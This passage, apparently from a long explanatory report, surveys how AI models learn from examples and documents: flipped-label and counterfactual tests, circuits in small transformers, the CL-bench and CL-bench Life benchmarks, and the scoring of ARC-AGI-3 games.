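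But following examples may take little more than copying. Mishra and colleagues also built a classifier that found the most similar examples and returned their most common label, with no language model in the final step. On two of their three datasets, it recovered 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the same examples. An evaluator who supplies examples that closely resemble the test questions should run a classifier like this as a baseline, or choose examples that don't reveal the answers.

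There appear to be no public flipped-label results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The test would be cheap to run on all three. The prompt would need to avoid mentioning that the labels are reversed, because otherwise a model could follow that instruction without learning the reversal from the examples.

### Reading a curve over the number of examples

Plotting accuracy against the number of examples shows how many a model needed, which a single figure for the gain does not. Chollet criticized measures of skill for the same omission. The evaluator tests the same questions with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, repeats each test with several randomly chosen sets of examples, and plots the average scores with a line for the score that guessing would earn. The tests are repeated because one lucky set can raise a score by several points.

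The score with no examples is the baseline. With ordinary labels, it reflects the model's prior knowledge and how well the instruction conveys the task. With meaningless labels, it should be close to chance, and a higher score suggests that the prompt reveals which label stands for which class. With flipped labels, a capable model starts far below chance when graded against the flipped key.

The slope of the curve shows how much each additional example helps, and so how efficiently the model uses them. The plateau, where more examples stop helping, shows the most this model can gain from examples of this kind, though it may also reflect errors in the answer key. If the curve is still rising at 32 examples, the measured gain is only a lower limit.

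Suppose model E scores 55%, 85%, 86% and 86% with 0, 2, 8 and 32 examples, while model F scores 50%, 55%, 68% and 86%. Both finish at 86%, but E nearly reaches that score with only two examples. E may be a very efficient learner, or the two examples may have identified a task it already knew. Repeating the test with random labels would help distinguish these explanations. If E still reaches 85%, it learned almost nothing from the input-label pairs. F's gradual improvement looks more like learning from the pairs, and it should disappear with random labels.

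Pan and colleagues found that large models did not improve when given more examples with random labels. They did improve with more examples when the labels were meaningless, though less steeply on harder tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Min and colleagues tested models of at most 13 billion weights and saw little improvement beyond eight examples, even with correct labels.

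### Altered versions of familiar tasks

Changing a task's rules rather than its labels tests whether a model's skill extends beyond the task's usual form. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed one condition in each of 11 tasks that language models did well. In base 9, for example, 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. Other prompts described a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, or a chess game in which knights and bishops swap starting positions. A model with a general method for addition or programming should do about as well on both versions of a task.

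A model might fail because it ignored the new condition, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question that depends on the same condition. For base 9, they asked which number comes after 28, and a model that understood the rule would answer 30. If it got this right but still failed the additions, its problem was applying the rule.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 scored above chance on most altered tasks, but consistently and substantially lower than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues inferred that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. This inference requires both versions to be equally hard in themselves, which is easier to defend for arithmetic in base 9 than for drawing a picture upside down.

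Apparently no one has published a rerun of all 11 tasks on recent frontier models, but related tests suggest that these models now have little trouble with the simplest changes. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares two kinds of problem. In the simpler kind, the prompt states a change to a program. In the harder kind, the model must first infer something hidden about what happened, then work out what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI's o4-mini and the open model QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on stated changes in code but scored less than half on the harder problems. Base-9 addition is also a stated change, since the prompt gives the new rule, so the weakness that Wu and colleagues found in 2023 may have largely disappeared in models trained to reason at length.

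Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a prompt that contradicts what it has learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained this way on problems whose stated rules contradicted known facts. The score of the model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and that of the model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Their written reasoning often returned to the familiar fact. Larger models also had room to improve on open-ended questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asks models to trace the consequences of a changed premise, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.11. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and these are absolute scores, so they don't show how much the changed premise lowered performance.

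In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on altered tasks while varying the number of examples in the prompt. They edited pictures so that a peacock had three legs or a stop sign was diamond-shaped, then asked models to count the legs or name the shape. Models often gave the usual answer instead of the visible one. With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 points on the edited pictures but by only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught it how to format an answer, both scores should have risen by similar amounts.

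Wang and colleagues propose that the model already had two methods, recalling the usual number of legs and inspecting the picture, and that the examples shifted it towards inspection. Such a shift is closer to task recognition than to task learning, even though the answers contradict prior knowledge. The examples helped much less where the underlying visual skill was weak. Success on an altered task can therefore mean that a model switched to a better method it already had. Testing the same skill on material with no usual answer, such as abstract shapes, helps to show whether this happened.

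### Are emergent abilities only in-context learning?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) argue that supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores. Such abilities worry safety researchers because the next model might gain a dangerous one without warning.

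Earlier tests for emergence often put worked examples in the prompt or used instruction-tuned models, which developers have fine-tuned on requests paired with good answers. Lu and colleagues treat examples in a prompt as a form of training, so in their view success on a task with examples doesn't show that the model already had the ability. They tested 20 models on 22 tasks, 14 of which earlier work had classed as emergent. With neither examples nor instruction tuning, only two tasks still showed clear emergence in the GPT models. One tested the grammar of invented words and the other tested recall of facts about Hinduism, and neither required reasoning.

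However, removing the examples also removes information about what the user wants. An untuned model continues text and may not treat a question as something to answer, so it could fail because it doesn't recognize the task, even if it's able to do it. Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewriting the prompts and checking samples of the output by hand, which weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it.

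Their reassurance about safety is harder to accept. They argue that in-context learning is predictable because smaller models show it to a lesser degree. But Wei and colleagues found that only large models could follow flipped labels, and that accuracy on some meaningless-label tasks rose from chance to over 80% between one model and the next. For misuse, it also matters little whether a model can do something unaided if a few examples in a prompt are enough to make it do so.

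The experiments cover only models up to the GPT-3 generation, and memory and examples aren't enough to explain newer ones. Reinforcement learning can teach a model methods of reasoning as well as facts, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score is hard to attribute to recall. Lu and colleagues could reply that tuned models internally turn an instruction into something like a set of examples, but that explanation would fit almost any success by a tuned model. Outsiders also can't repeat the original experiment on Astra without access to its untuned version.

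### Do tuned models inherit their base model's limits?

Some of the same researchers tested part of this reply on open models. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. They compared each tuned model's scores without examples in the prompt to its base model's scores with examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. The researchers concluded that pre-training data limits what both kinds of model can do, and that the tuning data has some added influence.

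A correlation is weak evidence for a limit. If tuning raised every score by 20 points, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly even though the tuned model could do far more. Some tasks are also harder than others, which would produce a correlation between almost any two models' scores.

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models better at learning new names for labels but worse at overriding the labels' old meanings. Tuning improved the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points. When labels were flipped and answers were scored against the original labels, untuned PaLM models' accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no tuned version fell below chance. Mishra and colleagues' fine-tuning also strengthened the original mapping in all six combinations of model and dataset.

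Reinforcement learning could raise the limit of what a base model can do or only make its rare successes common. A small experiment in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) offers some support for both. It trained Ministral 3 8B on problems about 12 physical mechanisms, with between zero and four examples of each. The model learned one mechanism, an error in radar measurements of speed, without any examples, although it had produced no correct solutions before training. General practice on its own verified solutions to other problems raised its success rate to between 0.2% and 1.1% per attempt, so there were some correct solutions for reinforcement learning to reward. An apparent limit may therefore be a success rate too low for a few tests to detect, which practice on other problems can raise. The experiment didn't meet its preset criterion for showing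 that examples helped, so its results are at best suggestive.

### Mechanisms in small transformers

Scores alone can't show how a model uses its examples, so some researchers examine the computation itself, usually in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Training adjusts a model's weights by a method called gradient descent. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed an early hypothesis that a transformer carries out a similar procedure on the examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. During training, attention-only transformers developed weights that matched a design for this procedure. Bigoulaeva and colleagues note that evidence from language models is mixed.

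In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found separate circuits that correspond roughly to task learning and task recognition. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next symbol given only the current one. They varied the number of chains in the training data, then tested the network on sequences from both old and new chains.

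One circuit, called an induction head, estimates the probabilities from the sequence itself:

**probability that B follows A ≈ times B has followed A ÷ times any symbol has followed A**

In the sequence A B A C A B A B A, for instance, B follows A three times and C follows it once, so the circuit gives B a 75% probability of coming next. The network's first layer attaches to each symbol a record of the symbol before it. The second layer finds the places where that record matches the current symbol and reads off what came next. The circuit works on chains that were never in the training data.

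The other circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, identifies which stored chain produced the sequence. It converts each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers and averages these lists over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and later parts of the network use it with the current symbol to retrieve that chain's probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network's predictions followed the first chain. This circuit needs a shorter sequence than the induction head to predict well, but its memorising form fails on new chains.

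The circuit the network ended up with depended on the number of training chains. With fewer than about 94, the network memorised them. With more, it formed the induction head first. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, further training then replaced the induction head with memorised chains, so the network got better on its training data but lost its ability to handle new chains. Above that number, the network kept the induction head, apparently because it lacked the capacity to store and retrieve all the chains. Gibson and colleagues explain the 94-chain threshold as a race between the two circuits. Slowing the induction head's development roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain it was processing raised it tenfold.

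Parts of this account carry over to large models. Researchers first identified induction heads in large language models and have since found task vectors there, although Gibson and colleagues write that nobody had yet found a circuit in those models that produces the vectors. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities during the pre-training of language models. They found that the abilities also competed there, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

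The thresholds themselves can't carry over to large models, because they depend on the network's size and on artificial data in which only neighbouring symbols matter. Human language has much longer patterns, and a large model has many more layers in which to combine circuits. The two circuits also don't match the two kinds of learning exactly. With enough varied training data and a long enough task vector, the task recognition head could also predict sequences from new chains, by encoding their probabilities instead of looking up a stored set. Finding a task vector inside a large model therefore wouldn't prove that the model was recalling a known task.

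## Can models learn new knowledge from a document?

The best-known early test of learning from a document used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer and colleagues gave models several hundred pages of reference material, including a linguist's grammar, a word list and sentences paired with English translations, then had them translate new sentences. They scored the results with chrF, which uses a scale of 0 to 100 to measure how closely the short strings of characters in a translation match those in a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

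The models could hardly have learned Kalamang in training, so they clearly learned something from the prompt, which contained both grammatical explanations and sentences paired with their translations. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues separated the two and found that almost all of the improvement came from the paired sentences. The grammatical explanations added little to translation, although they did help with tasks such as labelling the parts of a word.

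### CL-bench

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, published CL-bench, a much broader test of context learning. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a document or collection of documents. The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest has about 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some of the content, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered some real material, for example by changing scientific definitions. The rest came from obscure or very recent sources.

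The experts also wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria. A model solves a task only if its answer meets every criterion. The table shows the four categories and the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested at launch.

| Category | Example | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Deciding a case under invented laws | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% |
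| Rule system application | Writing code in a new language | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Troubleshooting with a product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Finding a law in experimental data | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% |

GPT-5.1 scored highest overall, solving 23.7% of the tasks, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. The ten models averaged 17.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, lower than GPT-5.1 even though it is newer.

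Models averaged 11.8% in the last category, about 6 points below the others. Dou and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of induction, since a model must work out a law from data instead of applying one that the document states. Their more detailed results don't entirely fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks on experimental data, well above its overall score, but 16.8% of those on observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments. The last category also has the longest inputs on average, which may explain part of its gap with the others.

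### The control without the document

Dou and colleagues removed the documents from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks to check that the tasks required them. GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of these tasks, so its learning gain is about 23 points, nearly its whole score.

However, the all-items rule also applies to the control. A model could know most of an answer from memory and still fail because the rubric requires one figure or label that appears only in the document. If a model passed 70% of the items without the document, and the items were independent, it would solve about 0.3% of tasks of average length. The 0.9% result shows that models need the document for a complete answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer they already knew.

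A control that counts individual items avoids this problem. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) used one to produce training questions from 3,515 public documents. A model first rewrote each document by renaming people and products, changing numbers and reordering lists. Another model then answered each question with and without the rewritten document. The team kept a question only if the answer passed at least 60% of the items with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. About a third of the questions initially failed this check.

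Before the team rewrote one well-known technical standard, a model answered questions about it perfectly with no document in the prompt. After the rewrite, the model scored close to zero without the document. Evaluators who use real documents should also test the model without them, even when the documents seem obscure.

### What the models got wrong

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error. One answer could contain several types, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

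| Type of error | GPT-5.1 | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored relevant material | 55.3% | 55.3–66.3% |
| Misused the material | 61.5% | 60.0–66.0% |
| Broke a format instruction | 35.3% | 33.0–45.8% |
| Refused to answer | 1.4% | 0.3–3.3% |

Stronger models tended to ignore less of the document, but they misused it about as often as weaker ones did. In one task, the document was a programming manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that was not in the manual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone's number and the destination, which were both in the prompt. The answer passed two of the four grading items.

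### The all-items rule

Dou and colleagues describe context learning in frontier models as "remarkably poor". The scores alone don't establish this, because a model can learn most of what a document teaches and still fail the task. If a model has the same chance of passing every item, and the items are independent, then:

**chance of solving a task = (chance of passing one item)^(number of items)**

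With 16.6 items per task, a model with a 92% chance of passing each item solves about 25% of tasks. Raising that chance to 96% doubles the score to about 51%.

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort. It passed 76.0% of items, well below 92%, and solved 22.6% of tasks. If the items were independent, a model with that pass rate would solve about 1% of tasks. GPT-5.1 did much better because its errors clustered, so it missed many items on some tasks and none on others.

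Zhong and colleagues call most of the failures near misses, but their figures only partly support this. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one item on 281 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark. Counting those as solved would raise its score to about 37%. It missed at least two items on the other four-fifths of the tasks it failed. It passed an average of 71.9% of the items per task across all tasks, which implies an average of about 64% on the tasks it failed.

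GPT-5.1 therefore met most of the rubric requirements but seldom all of them. That is much more than barely learning, although some of the requirements it met may not have depended on the document. A careful person could also miss one of 16 requirements, but there is no human score for comparison. Dou and colleagues did not test people, partly because the experts who wrote the documents already knew the content and other people might lack the background to follow it.

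Strict grading lowers the scores of newer models too. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on business cases. The model scored 88.0% under standard scoring and 50.9% when only complete answers counted.

The strict rule is appropriate when the evaluator wants to know whether a response is usable as written. A drone company, for example, can't use a flight plan that omits airspace clearance, however good the rest is. But an evaluator who wants to know what a malicious user could achieve with a manual and a model should also consider partial scores, because the user could notice a missing step and ask again.

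### A model as grader

CL-bench has 31,607 rubric items, too many to grade by hand for every new model, so it uses GPT-5.1 as the grader. Dou and colleagues had people check its verdicts on 100 answers and found them more than 90% accurate. Because GPT-5.1 was also grading its own answers, they repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max, whose verdicts matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time. This makes a large bias in favor of its own answers unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a bias as small as 2.6 points, which was GPT-5.1's lead over Claude Opus 4.5.

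The all-items rule also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of correct items, it would fail about 15% of perfect answers to tasks with 16.6 items. If it wrongly accepted incorrect items, some flawed answers would pass. Publishing the item pass rate alongside the task score would help, since an occasional grading error barely changes the item pass rate.

### CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life* (2026) applies the same method to everyday material. Its 405 tasks use group chats, notes, successive drafts, fitness records and game logs, with an average context of 19,400 tokens and a maximum of 170,800. Of the ten models tested at launch, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 19.3%, and the average was 13.8%. Without the context, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% of the tasks.

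The paper also reports scores under a more lenient rule. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of tasks, but all of them on only 19%. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same as the threshold rose, so requiring every criterion lowers the models' scores much more than it changes their order.

The documents in CL-bench often state rules outright, but much of the difficulty with everyday material is working out which information still applies. In group chats, the most common error was confusing people's roles. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that the person who had created a work channel was the senior member of the team, when someone else made the final decisions. Fitness and other self-tracking records were hardest, with a top score of 10.4%, because the model has to find a trend across many small entries.

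Users also leave requirements out of their final request. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who pasted in 50 chess games and mentioned being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models in the study replied in chess notation. The models passed 81% of the rubric items whose wording largely appeared in the final request, but 67% of the others.

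CL-bench Life also uses GPT-5.1 as its grader, but shows it only the answer and the rubric. CL-bench Life found that adding the original context made the grader follow instructions less reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each agreed with GPT-5.1 on about 93% of verdicts. If the disagreements were spread at random, two graders would disagree on at least one rubric item in about 60% of tasks. Many of those tasks would fail under both graders, so the effect on the final score would be smaller.

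### Scores in late 2026

The table compares some of the launch results with scores from September and October 2026. In all of them, the models answered directly, without the added steps described in the next part.

| Model | Tested by | Date (2026) | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Dou and colleagues | February | 23.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | *CL-bench Life* | April | – | 19.3% |
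| Hy4-preview | AllSpark Team | September | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AllSpark Team | September | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | AllSpark Team | September | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | AllSpark Team | September | 20.9% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | Qi and colleagues | October | – | 17.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Qi and colleagues | October | – | 12.1% |

The best of these CL-bench scores rose by about 4 points in seven months, while other benchmarks became saturated. But the tests did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they show slow progress only among the models tested, and don't show how well the strongest public models learn from documents. Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page is not an independent check, because it takes its results from the benchmark's own leaderboard.

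Hy4-preview had the highest score on both tests, and its developer, Tencent, helped build both. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* page describes training data based on the work of the company's experts, including office tasks with "messy context spread across many files". Training on similar work may therefore explain part of the model's lead. All developers have had access to the CL-bench tasks since February, so contamination is a greater risk for recent models than it was when the benchmark launched.

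Targeted training can raise the scores considerably without a larger model. The AllSpark Team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on about 9,600 of the team's document questions, first by fine-tuning it on a stronger model's answers and then by reinforcement learning. Its CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 24.6%, slightly above GPT-5.1's at launch. On CL-bench Life, which resembled the training questions less, its score rose from 8.4% to 13.8%. The model also improved from 57.7% to 69.3% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, so following instructions better may explain some of the other gains.

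### Turning documents into skills

A model can also get more from a document by first writing notes on how to use it. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated this with several copies of the same model. One copy writes test questions and rubrics about the document, and another answers them using the document and a file of written rules, or "skills". A separate grader marks the answers. Other copies then diagnose the failures and revise the file. After five rounds, the system retests every version of the file on some of the easiest and hardest questions and keeps the best one.

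On CL-bench, the skills raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and the older GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. Skills that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single attempt added only 1 point. GPT-4.1 scored lower with the file from the fifth round (14.7%) than with the file from the first (15.9%), because the questions had become more extreme and the rules too specialised.

The notes also helped models that had not written them. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with GPT-5.1's notes, almost as much as with its own. GPT-5.1 scored 23.1% with GPT-4.1's notes, compared with 25.8% with its own. The original document was in the prompt throughout, so the notes made its contents easier to apply rather than giving the models a new source of information.

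Zhong and colleagues used a simpler method, in which GPT-5.1 lists the document's requirements, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and fixes it. This raised the model's CL-bench score from 22.6% to 28.1%. The list alone raised it to 26.1%, while a list from a different task lowered it to 19.8%. The prompts included sample requirements from other tasks, written in the style of the benchmark's rubrics. Without those samples, the full method scored 26.7%, so about 1.5 points may have come from showing the model the kinds of requirements the rubrics usually contain.

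In most of the remaining failures, GPT-5.1 had identified the requirement but did not follow it in the final answer. Of the items it still missed, 83% were on its own list of what the document required.

Some of the improvement from such methods comes from general instructions that don't depend on the particular document. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the same instructions for every task, such as to include every item that meets the user's criterion and to show the figures behind a total. These alone raised its CL-bench Life score from 12.1% to 17.0%. This gain is due to elicitation, so the original score understated what the model could do with the material. Adding questions specific to each request raised the score to 18.8%. A final check and repair lowered it to 16.5%, although the share of items passed rose slightly.

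Qi and colleagues also compared the token use and solve rates of several methods across four models. Answering directly used about 25,000 tokens per task and solved 14.6% of tasks, while their full method used 123,000 and solved 21.0%. A method from *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), which converts the context into structured rules and programs that check the answer, used 93,000 tokens and solved 18.1%. Si and colleagues' skills took about 2.8 million tokens and solved 17.5%. Skills make more sense for a company manual that staff consult every day, because they need to be written only once.

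### Separating learning from format and length

A low score on a document test may mean that the model didn't learn the content, missed a format instruction or lost track of a long text. An evaluator can estimate how much each problem contributed by changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the manual | 5% | – |
| Full manual | 40% | +35 |
| Full manual, with format rules repeated in the question | 52% | +12 |
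| Relevant pages only, with format rules repeated | 60% | +8 |
| Same kind of task and length, but with familiar content | 85% | +25 |

The manual produces a learning gain of 35 points. The model loses 12 points to missed format rules and 8 to the length of the manual. It loses another 25 points, which is the best estimate of how much having to learn something new lowers its score. Even with familiar content, the model fails 15% of the time, perhaps because the tasks are hard or the grader makes mistakes. Changing the conditions in a different order could give somewhat different figures, so the evaluator should try more than one order.

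Published results don't allow such a clean separation. On CL-bench, 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a format error, but many of them probably contained other errors. Perfect formatting would have left its score at 23.7% if all of them did, and raised it to about 51% if none did. Publishing how often each combination of errors occurred would narrow this range. On CL-bench Life, only 11% to 16% of failed answers had format errors, yet scores were lower than on CL-bench, so format can't be the main problem there.

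Format and content are also hard to separate. Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of CL-bench's items as tests of local rules about how to answer and 22.6% as tests of content, and left the rest unclassified. But many of these rules have little to do with layout. For instance, one document requires a log to include an exact warning whenever an event number is missing, so a model that omits the warning has failed to apply something the document teaches. Of the rule items, 95.5% had a basis in the task or its document, so few were arbitrary preferences of the graders. GPT-5.1 passed 76.7% of the rule items and 73.4% of the content items, so it was no worse at following the rules than at getting the content right.

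The evidence on whether longer documents are harder to learn from is mixed. On CL-bench, most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% of those above 32,000. CL-bench Life, however, found no consistent decline with length when models reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 did best there on contexts above 32,000 tokens, with 23.1%. Longer documents may also contain harder material, so an evaluator could isolate the effect of length by adding irrelevant pages to a short document and asking the same questions.

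Comparing how models handle new and familiar content requires two versions of the same document. The AllSpark Team's rewriting method could produce them, since changing the names and numbers in a technical standard barely alters its length or structure. A much lower score on the rewritten version would suggest reliance on memory, as with Wu and colleagues' altered tasks. *CLBench-V* (2026), a related benchmark that includes images, separates failures by using three levels of task: finding evidence in the context, applying new information and learning new knowledge.

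## How quickly do models learn an unfamiliar game?

Someone who starts a new game without instructions has to discover the rules by trying moves and watching what changes, so the number of moves they need indicates how fast they learn. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from March 2026, tests AI models this way. It is part of a series that grew out of Chollet's proposal to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. The top score rose from below 1% to 100% within nine months, but the same model's score can vary by more than 30 points depending on what the harness lets it remember.

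### The earlier puzzles

The first benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids, each paired with the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the output. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and the difference between inside and outside.

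ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds to solve a typical puzzle from the first set and about 300 for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded this nonprofit in 2024 to run the benchmarks and a yearly competition.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), citing results the Foundation released on December 4, reports that the 2026 winner solved 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Because the teams built their systems for these puzzles, the scores show more about how far specialised effort can go on one class of task than about how a general-purpose model copes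 with something new.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell, depending on what the game allows. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning.

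In an invented example, a player might find that one key moves a small square, that the square can't pass through walls, and that touching a certain shape changes its colour. The player would discover only after some wandering that the level ends when the square reaches a frame of the same colour. The next level might add a second square that moves in the opposite direction.

Real games have at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

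The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, and aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play solves the first level of one game once in 355 tries. A player that learns nothing about a game will therefore score close to zero, so nearly all of a score on ARC-AGI-3 is gain from learning the game, as on a test of newly invented rules.

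Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test frontier models over the internet, accepting a small risk that they leak. It keeps the last 55 for the competition, where entries run offline. The private games use different mechanics from the public ones so that developers can't prepare for them by practising on the public games.

The Foundation's documents are inconsistent about which games are harder. The paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's more recent testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Either way, scores on the public games aren't directly comparable with scores on the private or semi-private ones.

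### The human baseline

The Foundation tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. They played each game once, without instructions, and could restart a level but not go back to an earlier one. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

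The claim that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another.

The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. When four or five people completed the level, the Foundation uses the third-lowest count. It originally used the second-lowest, but changed this in April 2026, partly because a lucky early choice could give one player an unusually low count. The baseline excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so it is more demanding than an average participant's performance.

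### The scoring formulas

The Foundation calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency. It first scores each level that the model completes:

**level score = (human baseline actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15**

A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. The level scores then combine into a score for the game, with each level weighted by its number:

**game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers**

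A cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed:

**maximum game score = sum of completed level numbers ÷ sum of all level numbers**

The total is the plain average of the game scores. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

The table gives a worked example for a simplified five-level game with a human baseline of 10 actions per level. The model completes the first four levels with growing difficulty, then fails the fifth.

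| Level and weight | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | 2.5 |

The game score is 2.5 ÷ 15, or 16.7%. The cap is higher, at 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, so it has no effect here. The model completed four-fifths of the levels but scored a sixth of the marks, mainly because the formula squares the ratio. Without squaring, the score would be 30%.

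The Foundation squares the ratio so that a player who needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit rather than half. To save money, it also stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions. A model that completes a level just within that limit scores only 4%, so the cutoff has little effect on scores.

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum level score. Its text gives 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum at 115%. The maximum matters when a model makes up for a weak level with strong ones. If a model needed only 8 actions on each of the first four levels in the example above, it could take up to 11 on the fifth under the current rules and still score 100% for the game, compared with 16 under the paper's formula.

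### What the score leaves out

A forum user, momom2, complains that the Foundation chose its metrics to guarantee high human scores and to punish anything below human level. The criticism is fair when applied to the comparison between "100%" for people and "below 1%" for models, because the first figure is the share of games that at least two people could solve, while the second is an efficiency score. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which is a better figure to compare with a model's score.

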